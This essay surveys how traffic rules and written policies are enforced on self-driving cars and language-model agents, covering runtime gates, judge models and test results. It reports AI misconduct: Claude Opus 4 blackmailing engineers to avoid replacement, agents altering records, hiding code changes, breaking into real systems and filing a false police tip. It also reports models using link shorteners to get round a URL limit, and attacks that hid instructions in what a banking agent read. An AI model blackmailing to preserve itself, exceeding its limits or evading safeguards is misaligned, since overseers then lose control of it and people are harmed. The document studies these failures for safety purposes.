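Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that the Austin school district had recorded 23 violations by late January, some of them after the recall. In one of these, on 12 January, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by US accident investigators. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This violation had nothing to do with ranking, and a shield with the right formula would also have let the car pass, because the bus was wrongly labelled as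 having no active signals.

Five other vehicles passed the same bus. According to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026), Waymo is confident that it does better around school buses than human drivers do. It refused the district's request to stop operating near schools at the start and end of the day. Even if Waymo is right, a comparison of risk doesn't make any of the 23 passes legal.

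NHTSA has treated legality as an issue in its own right with Waymo, more openly than it did with Tesla. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) states that the investigation covers the system's ability to follow traffic laws concerning school buses. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix had worked, since most of the incidents happened after it. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

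Crashes can also happen without any established breach of the law. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Blad quotes Waymo as saying that its car had braked from about 17 to under 6 miles per hour, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. Investigators are still examining whether the Waymo car kept to the speed limit.

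### Who may fix the ranking

In one of nuTonomy's experiments, two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and the car can't avoid hitting one of them. If the rulebook ranks all collisions equally, the car swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more room to brake and so hits at a lower speed. If the rulebook ranks collisions that would be the car's own fault as worse, the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle driving on the wrong side, even though the impact is harder, because that collision would not be its fault.

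Censi and colleagues argue that engineers shouldn't make such choices. They want national or global regulations, drawn up after public debate, to set the priorities on safety and liability, and would leave the rest to manufacturers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give regulators a narrower role, helping to set the numbers in a model that industry has designed. Maierhofer and colleagues hold that much of the answer is already in statutes and court decisions, and that engineers need lawyers to help them find it. Relying on existing law avoids giving companies or regulators new power, but courts usually rule only after something has gone wrong, and the law may give no answer, as the zip rule shows.

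Companies have chosen first and regulators have objected afterwards. Tesla's rolling stops were in use for fifteen months. A public ranking of rules would at least expose such choices earlier, but it would need a lot of detail. Censi and colleagues estimate that full coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules, which makes 19,900 pairs, so they propose ranking about a dozen groups instead. Waymo's error would have been easy to miss in a ranking that coarse. Avoiding holding up a bus can conflict with the duty to stay stopped while children are crossing, so even this seemingly minor question isn't one for a manufacturer to settle alone.

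## Enforcing norms on agents built from language models

A car can do little besides steer, brake and accelerate, so engineers can work out which traffic rules apply to each manoeuvre. Agents built from language models can do far more. The model reads a request in plain language and carries it out through tool calls, which are commands to other software, such as "send this email" or "transfer this sum". If one of its tools is a web browser, it can reach any public page, and nobody can list in advance the situations it will meet or the norms that will apply. Engineers have responded with enforcers that sit between the model and its tools and check each call before it runs.

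### A rule for payments

AgentSpec (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is a small language for writing such checks. Each rule has a trigger, a list of conditions and a response. When the trigger occurs and all the conditions are true, AgentSpec can stop the agent, ask the user, run a preset action, or make the language model re-examine its plan. Because it can run preset actions, it has some of the power of an edit automaton, which can insert actions of its own.

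One of the rules has a planned bank transfer as its trigger. The condition is that the recipient isn't a family member, and the response is to ask the user. Suppose a user tells her agent to send $100 to Bob, meaning her son:

1. The model plans a call to the transfer tool, with Bob as the recipient.
2. AgentSpec intercepts the call before any money moves.
3. It evaluates the condition by running a short program that decides whether the recipient is family.
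4. If the recipient is her son, the payment goes through. If the model has picked a new employee who is also called Bob, AgentSpec shows her the transfer and cancels it unless she approves.

How well the rule works depends on the program in step 3. The employee gets the money if that program looks up first names, but not if it looks up account numbers. Whoever writes the program is in effect writing a constitutive norm about who counts as family.

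### Tests on code, household and driving tasks

Wang and colleagues first tested hand-written rules on an agent that writes and runs Python code. They gave it 750 requests for risky programs, such as one that posts sensitive files online. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these, or 79%. The paper reports over 90%, but its counts support that figure only if two kinds of request are excluded because the agent's code turned out not to contain the requested flaw. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs as a user would and let 58 run because they were harmless.

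The second test used a simulated household robot. Without rules, the robot carried out 79% of the hazardous tasks that involved breaking or dropping things, its worst category. With rules, it carried out no hazardous tasks in any category, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule prevented 96 of the 250 risky cases. It lets the robot pour liquid only onto things on an approved list, so the robot can water a houseplant but can't pour water over a laptop.

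In the driving test, a self-driving system using the rules complied fully in eight scenarios where it had previously broken a law or got stuck. Some of these laws, such as a 30 km/h limit in fog or rain, go beyond avoiding collisions. In the code and household tests, checking the conditions took under 3 milliseconds on average, which is negligible compared with the 10 to 25 seconds the agents need per task.

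The researchers wrote the code and household rules working from descriptions of the risks, so these results show that the rules catch the dangers they were written for. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model, which saw at most a tenth of the cases, did worse. They caught 87% of the risky code and prevented five of the eight driving violations. For the household robot, about 96% of the actions they blocked were risky, but they failed to block 29% of the risky actions. Given the guideline "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results", o1 wrote a rule that banned all pouring, including watering plants.

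### From company policies to checks on tool calls

Newer systems start from a company's written policy. Many researchers test them on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. According to *PolicyGuide* (2026), an agent must refuse some requests and carry out others, and it succeeds only if the company's database ends up in the right state and the agent's conversation meets further written criteria.

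Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a compiler that turns such a policy into a gate. A language model proposes rules, ordinary software checks them for defects, and the surviving rules decide on each tool call in microseconds without consulting a model. The gate accepts facts only from tool results and from what the user says, never from the agent's own claims. Yu and colleagues measured what share of the agent's state-changing calls, such as cancelling a booking, violated the policy:

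| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Without the gate | 66.3% (234 of 353 calls) | 30.8% (188 of 611) |
| With the gate | 2.6% (3 of 116) | 6.9% (40 of 582) |

The agent's instructions included the policy in both conditions. With the gate, the agent made only a third as many changes to airline bookings, but its task success did not fall. The size of the improvement depends on how one reads the policy. If a single "yes" from a customer can cover several changes, the airline figure without the gate is 36.8% rather than 66.3%.

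The compiler's checks matter because many of the proposed rules were unusable. The clause "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that perform authentication, until the user was authenticated. Another rule required the customer's approval to look up a flight's status. The compiler repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail ones for such defects. It can't check whether a working rule matches the policy's meaning, though replaying the rules over old conversations reveals some that block legitimate requests.

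*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) also checks the agent's plan before the agent starts. Suppose an airline's policy allows cancellation only within 24 hours of booking, and only after a check that the customer hasn't already flown. The agent plans to look up the reservation and cancel it if it was booked less than 24 hours ago. A program verifier searches every path through this plan, finds one that cancels without the check, and sends the plan back for repair. While the agent works, a monitor blocks any call that would break a rule given everything done so far. The agent can then consult the verified plan for another way to finish the task.

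On 207 tasks with four models, SOTERIA's agents never violated the specifications, whereas rival methods complied at most 93% of the time. This is largely by design, because the monitor blocks every call that would violate the specifications the researchers use to score compliance. Task completion is more informative. SOTERIA's agents completed 1.7 times as many tasks on average as agents using the best rival methods. A blocked agent seems to do much better when it has an approved alternative to the blocked call.

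Several other 2026 systems check whole sequences of calls, because a series of calls can do harm even when each one is ordinary. *VIGIL* (2026) turns each decision into a logic problem over the run so far and can identify the events responsible for a violation. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) uses metric first-order temporal logic, the language of the GDPR enforcers, to complement rules about single calls.

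### Robots that have already started to move

Unlike a tool call, which either runs or doesn't, a robot's action takes time and can go wrong halfway through. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) therefore add a software layer that both approves actions and monitors them as they are carried out. Before approving an action, it checks whether the agent may use the capability at all and whether the action fits the local policy, which can be stricter near people than in an empty laboratory. Once the robot is moving, the software can interrupt it, restore an earlier safe state or hand control to a person. The approval step is a form of regimentation, while the recovery step deals with violations that happen anyway.

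In 1,000 trials, run in simulation rather than on a real robot, the layer stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions. Rival methods that only filter actions in advance did equally well, but they detected none of the violations that arose when conditions changed during an action, while the new layer detected 61.3%. The layer also reduced the share of cases in which the robot carried on unsafely from 100% to 22.2%. Recovery succeeded in 90.7% of cases, though Qin and colleagues point out that some physical effects, such as dropping an object, are irreversible.

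### Missing rules, vague conditions and conflicts

An enforcer can fail because nobody wrote a rule for the situation. The rules that o1 wrote for the code agent protected the system files mentioned in its examples but not similar files beside them. A designer can instead forbid everything that isn't on a list, as the pouring rule does. Forgetting an object then causes a needless refusal rather than damage such as a ruined laptop. This works for prohibitions, but a list of permitted actions can't supply a duty that nobody wrote down, such as a care robot's duty to report a fall.

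In other cases the rule exists, but applying it takes judgement. One AgentSpec condition checks whether a message contains "sensitive" information. A program can search for passwords, but it can't easily tell that "he won't be needing his summer clothes" reveals a prognosis. Whether a message is "misleading" depends on what the reader already believes, which isn't in the message. Yu and colleagues exclude rules about what an agent may say from the scope of their gate.

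Two rules can also conflict. AgentSpec carries out the responses of every rule whose conditions are true and does not rank the rules, so an engineer has to build any priority into the conditions. O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models* asks what a model should do when it discovers that a user is breaking the law, if its instructions forbid it to aid illegal activity and require it to respect users' privacy. Software can sometimes detect such a conflict, as it did for the dressing robot, but people have to resolve it.

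Failures caused by vague terms and failures caused by conflicting rules need different repairs. Adding rules doesn't help an agent interpret a word like "misleading", and interpreting "sensitive" better doesn't help when two rules clearly apply and require opposite actions.

### When a language model judges the condition

Engineers can handle words like "sensitive" by having a language model decide whether they apply. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), a second model reads the dialogue and judges each state-changing tool call. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) trains guard models on labelled tool calls from ten families of policies. Every violation in its test set uses a tool the agent is allowed to use, so the guard must check the call's details.

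Suppose the norm is that an agent must never send sensitive information, or G (*send* → ¬*sensitive*). If a model labels what is sensitive, the enforcer only guarantees G (*send* → ¬*judged_sensitive*), meaning that the agent never sends anything the model has judged sensitive. The proof of this guarantee is as sound as any proof about a shield, but the agent can still send sensitive information that the model has mislabeled, and engineers can only estimate the model's error rate by testing.

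Every enforcer depends on its labels, but when a language model assigns them, its errors are harder to bound than a sensor's, partly because the agent can retry. Suppose a language model acting as judge misses 2% of violations, and an agent rewords a blocked message until it gets through. If the errors were independent, the probability that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, about one in three. An attacker can also plant text that misleads both the agent and the judge, since both read it. If the company replaces the judge with a newer model, the old error rate no longer applies. PolicyGuard's developers found that its quality dropped when they changed the model. Yu and colleagues rebuilt the system and found that it also made simulations take 74% longer.

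Engineers can limit how much depends on the model's interpretation by having it supply only the label, leaving everything that follows to fixed rules, and sending doubtful cases to a person. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) splits each policy clause into requirements about place, about time and order, and about the meaning of text, and checks each separately. The combined verdict records where each part came from, so a reader can see which part rests on an interpretation of text. The classifier in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* looks for models trying to escape a test environment. As soon as it flags something, it ends the task and alerts a human, so the model can't try again.

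A language model weakens the guarantee less when it helps write the rules before the agent runs. It may still misread the policy, but a person can find the mistake and correct it for all later runs.

### Training the agent to interpret norms

If someone has to interpret norms while the agent acts, the agent could do it itself. Anthropic's Constitutional AI is a well-known version of this idea. Ghoroghi describes it as a training technique in which a model criticises and revises its own answers based on written principles. The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors have proposed "law-following AI", agents designed to serve their users loyally but refuse illegal actions, at least when the stakes are high.

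The case for this approach rests on the open texture of rules, which leaves some cases unsettled until they arise, whereas a formula fixes its answers in advance. According to the O'Reilly commentary, making and enforcing laws would be much easier for humans too if people could write reasonable rules for every situation. A language model can consider the statute, the circumstances and the rule's purpose together. It can weigh a small breach of privacy against a medical emergency that no "unless" clause mentions, and recognise that an act is cruel or deceitful even if no policy covers it. A nursing home could explain a new custom to it in a sentence, without recompiling a shield.

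Training changes behaviour. In 96% of cases in pre-release tests, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being replaced, according to Ground News. Anthropic found that training worked best when it combined examples of good behaviour with material on the principles behind it, including documents about Claude's constitution. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards no longer attempted blackmail in testing and had perfect scores in evaluations of such misconduct.

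Good test results do not prove that an agent will comply with norms, because an evaluation samples only a few situations. If an agent passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. That would allow up to about 3,000 violations in a million tasks even if the tasks resembled the tests, and they may not. Anthropic has published case studies in which agents alter records or hide a change to code.

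A trained agent also applies its norms to the facts as it understands them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A norm against breaking into other people's computers gives little protection if the agent thinks the computers aren't real. A technical barrier would have worked whatever the agent believed, but in these cases the barrier had failed first.

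Many organisations buy their models and can't retrain them. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification* gives this as a reason for external checks in defence work, where suppliers update the models on their own schedule. An enforcer stays in place when the model changes. In the airline test, the NOMOS rules cut violations by an unrelated model, Llama-3.3-70B, from 86.9% to 7.1% of state-changing calls, although the model made only 28 such calls with the gate in place.

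### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, the model with the perfect scores, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists this among several cases in which models submitted sensitive forms on real sites. The model's job was to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. In the tip, it wrote that it remembered seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the page described no suspect. The tip went to spam and never reached an investigator. Anthropic found it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

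The agent's rules forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, as Anthropic explains in a passage quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. No rule forbade submitting forms in general, so the simplest explanation is that a rule was missing. But a false lead in a murder case is arguably "destructive", in which case the rule existed and the model misjudged whether it applied.

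Several kinds of rule might have covered the case:

| Rule | Would it have stopped the tip? | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Never submit a form | Yes | Also blocks searches and other harmless forms |
| Ask a person before submitting a form to a .gov address | No | The police site has a .com address |
| Ask a person before submitting any form | Yes, if the person reads it | Slow when an agent visits many pages |
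| Do not submit false statements | Only if the agent or a judge recognises the statement as false | Needs judgement |
| Do not break the law | Only if the agent recognises the act as illegal | Needs judgement, including about intent |

The first rule is a safety property, and the enforcer can suppress the act that violates it, so a monitor could have enforced it without understanding murder investigations. Blocking harmless forms is acceptable for an agent that practises on random websites, but it would stop an assistant from booking appointments.

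A rule against false statements fits what the agent did wrong much better. A judge model that compared the tip with the page could have detected that the agent had seen nobody and that there was no description to match. But the agent had the same information. According to Search Engine Journal, Anthropic's reading of the transcript is that Claude seemed to be producing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone. If so, a disposition against lying wouldn't have helped, because the agent didn't treat the tip as a lie. Law-following AI has the same problem, since offences of this kind usually require the person to know the information is false.

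Related cases show that an instruction alone isn't enough to prevent final submissions. In another evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a clear rule to stop before the final submission, but it submitted several forms because it wrongly expected a further confirmation page. A gate that blocked the submit action would not have depended on what the agent expected.

### Combining enforcement and training

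The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that most of the behaviour in its report was "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. Several models used link-shortening services to get past a limit on the length of web addresses, which was meant to block certain attacks. The short links complied with the limit but defeated its purpose, much as in norm avoidance. An enforcer facing such an agent has to anticipate every workaround. If training makes the agent stop or ask when it is blocked, the same rule protects against far more workarounds.

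Enforcement can cover the cases where a mistake in the agent's judgement would do the most harm. Yu and colleagues tested a banking assistant with a gate that permits payments only to recipients whom the user has named or who appear in past transactions. Attackers hid instructions in the material the assistant read, and they achieved their goal in 46.5% of attempts without the gate and in none with it. But when a user asked the assistant to pay a bill from a new company, the gate blocked the payment because the account number appeared only in the bill. The gate also allowed the agent to redirect money to someone the user had paid before, which happened in 8 of 288 attacks. An agent with good judgement could ask the user about the new company and question the odd payment to an old contact. If an attacker fooled the agent, the gate would still limit payments to permitted recipients.

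Ghoroghi argues that trained principles and runtime enforcement complement each other, since no society has relied on good character alone. Researchers have begun to build both from the same specification. *AgentLTL* (2026) uses checks on an agent's runs to measure, enforce and train compliance with procedures.

Anthropic used both approaches in response to its incidents. It is changing its training and fixing or removing training environments that encourage workarounds. It also installed measures that detect and block such actions. These stopped every reported case in the company's tests, but it already knew about those cases, so the result is weak evidence of how the measures would handle new ones. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the report doesn't give the number of incidents or how often they occurred. The company has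 cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that the measures work reliably.
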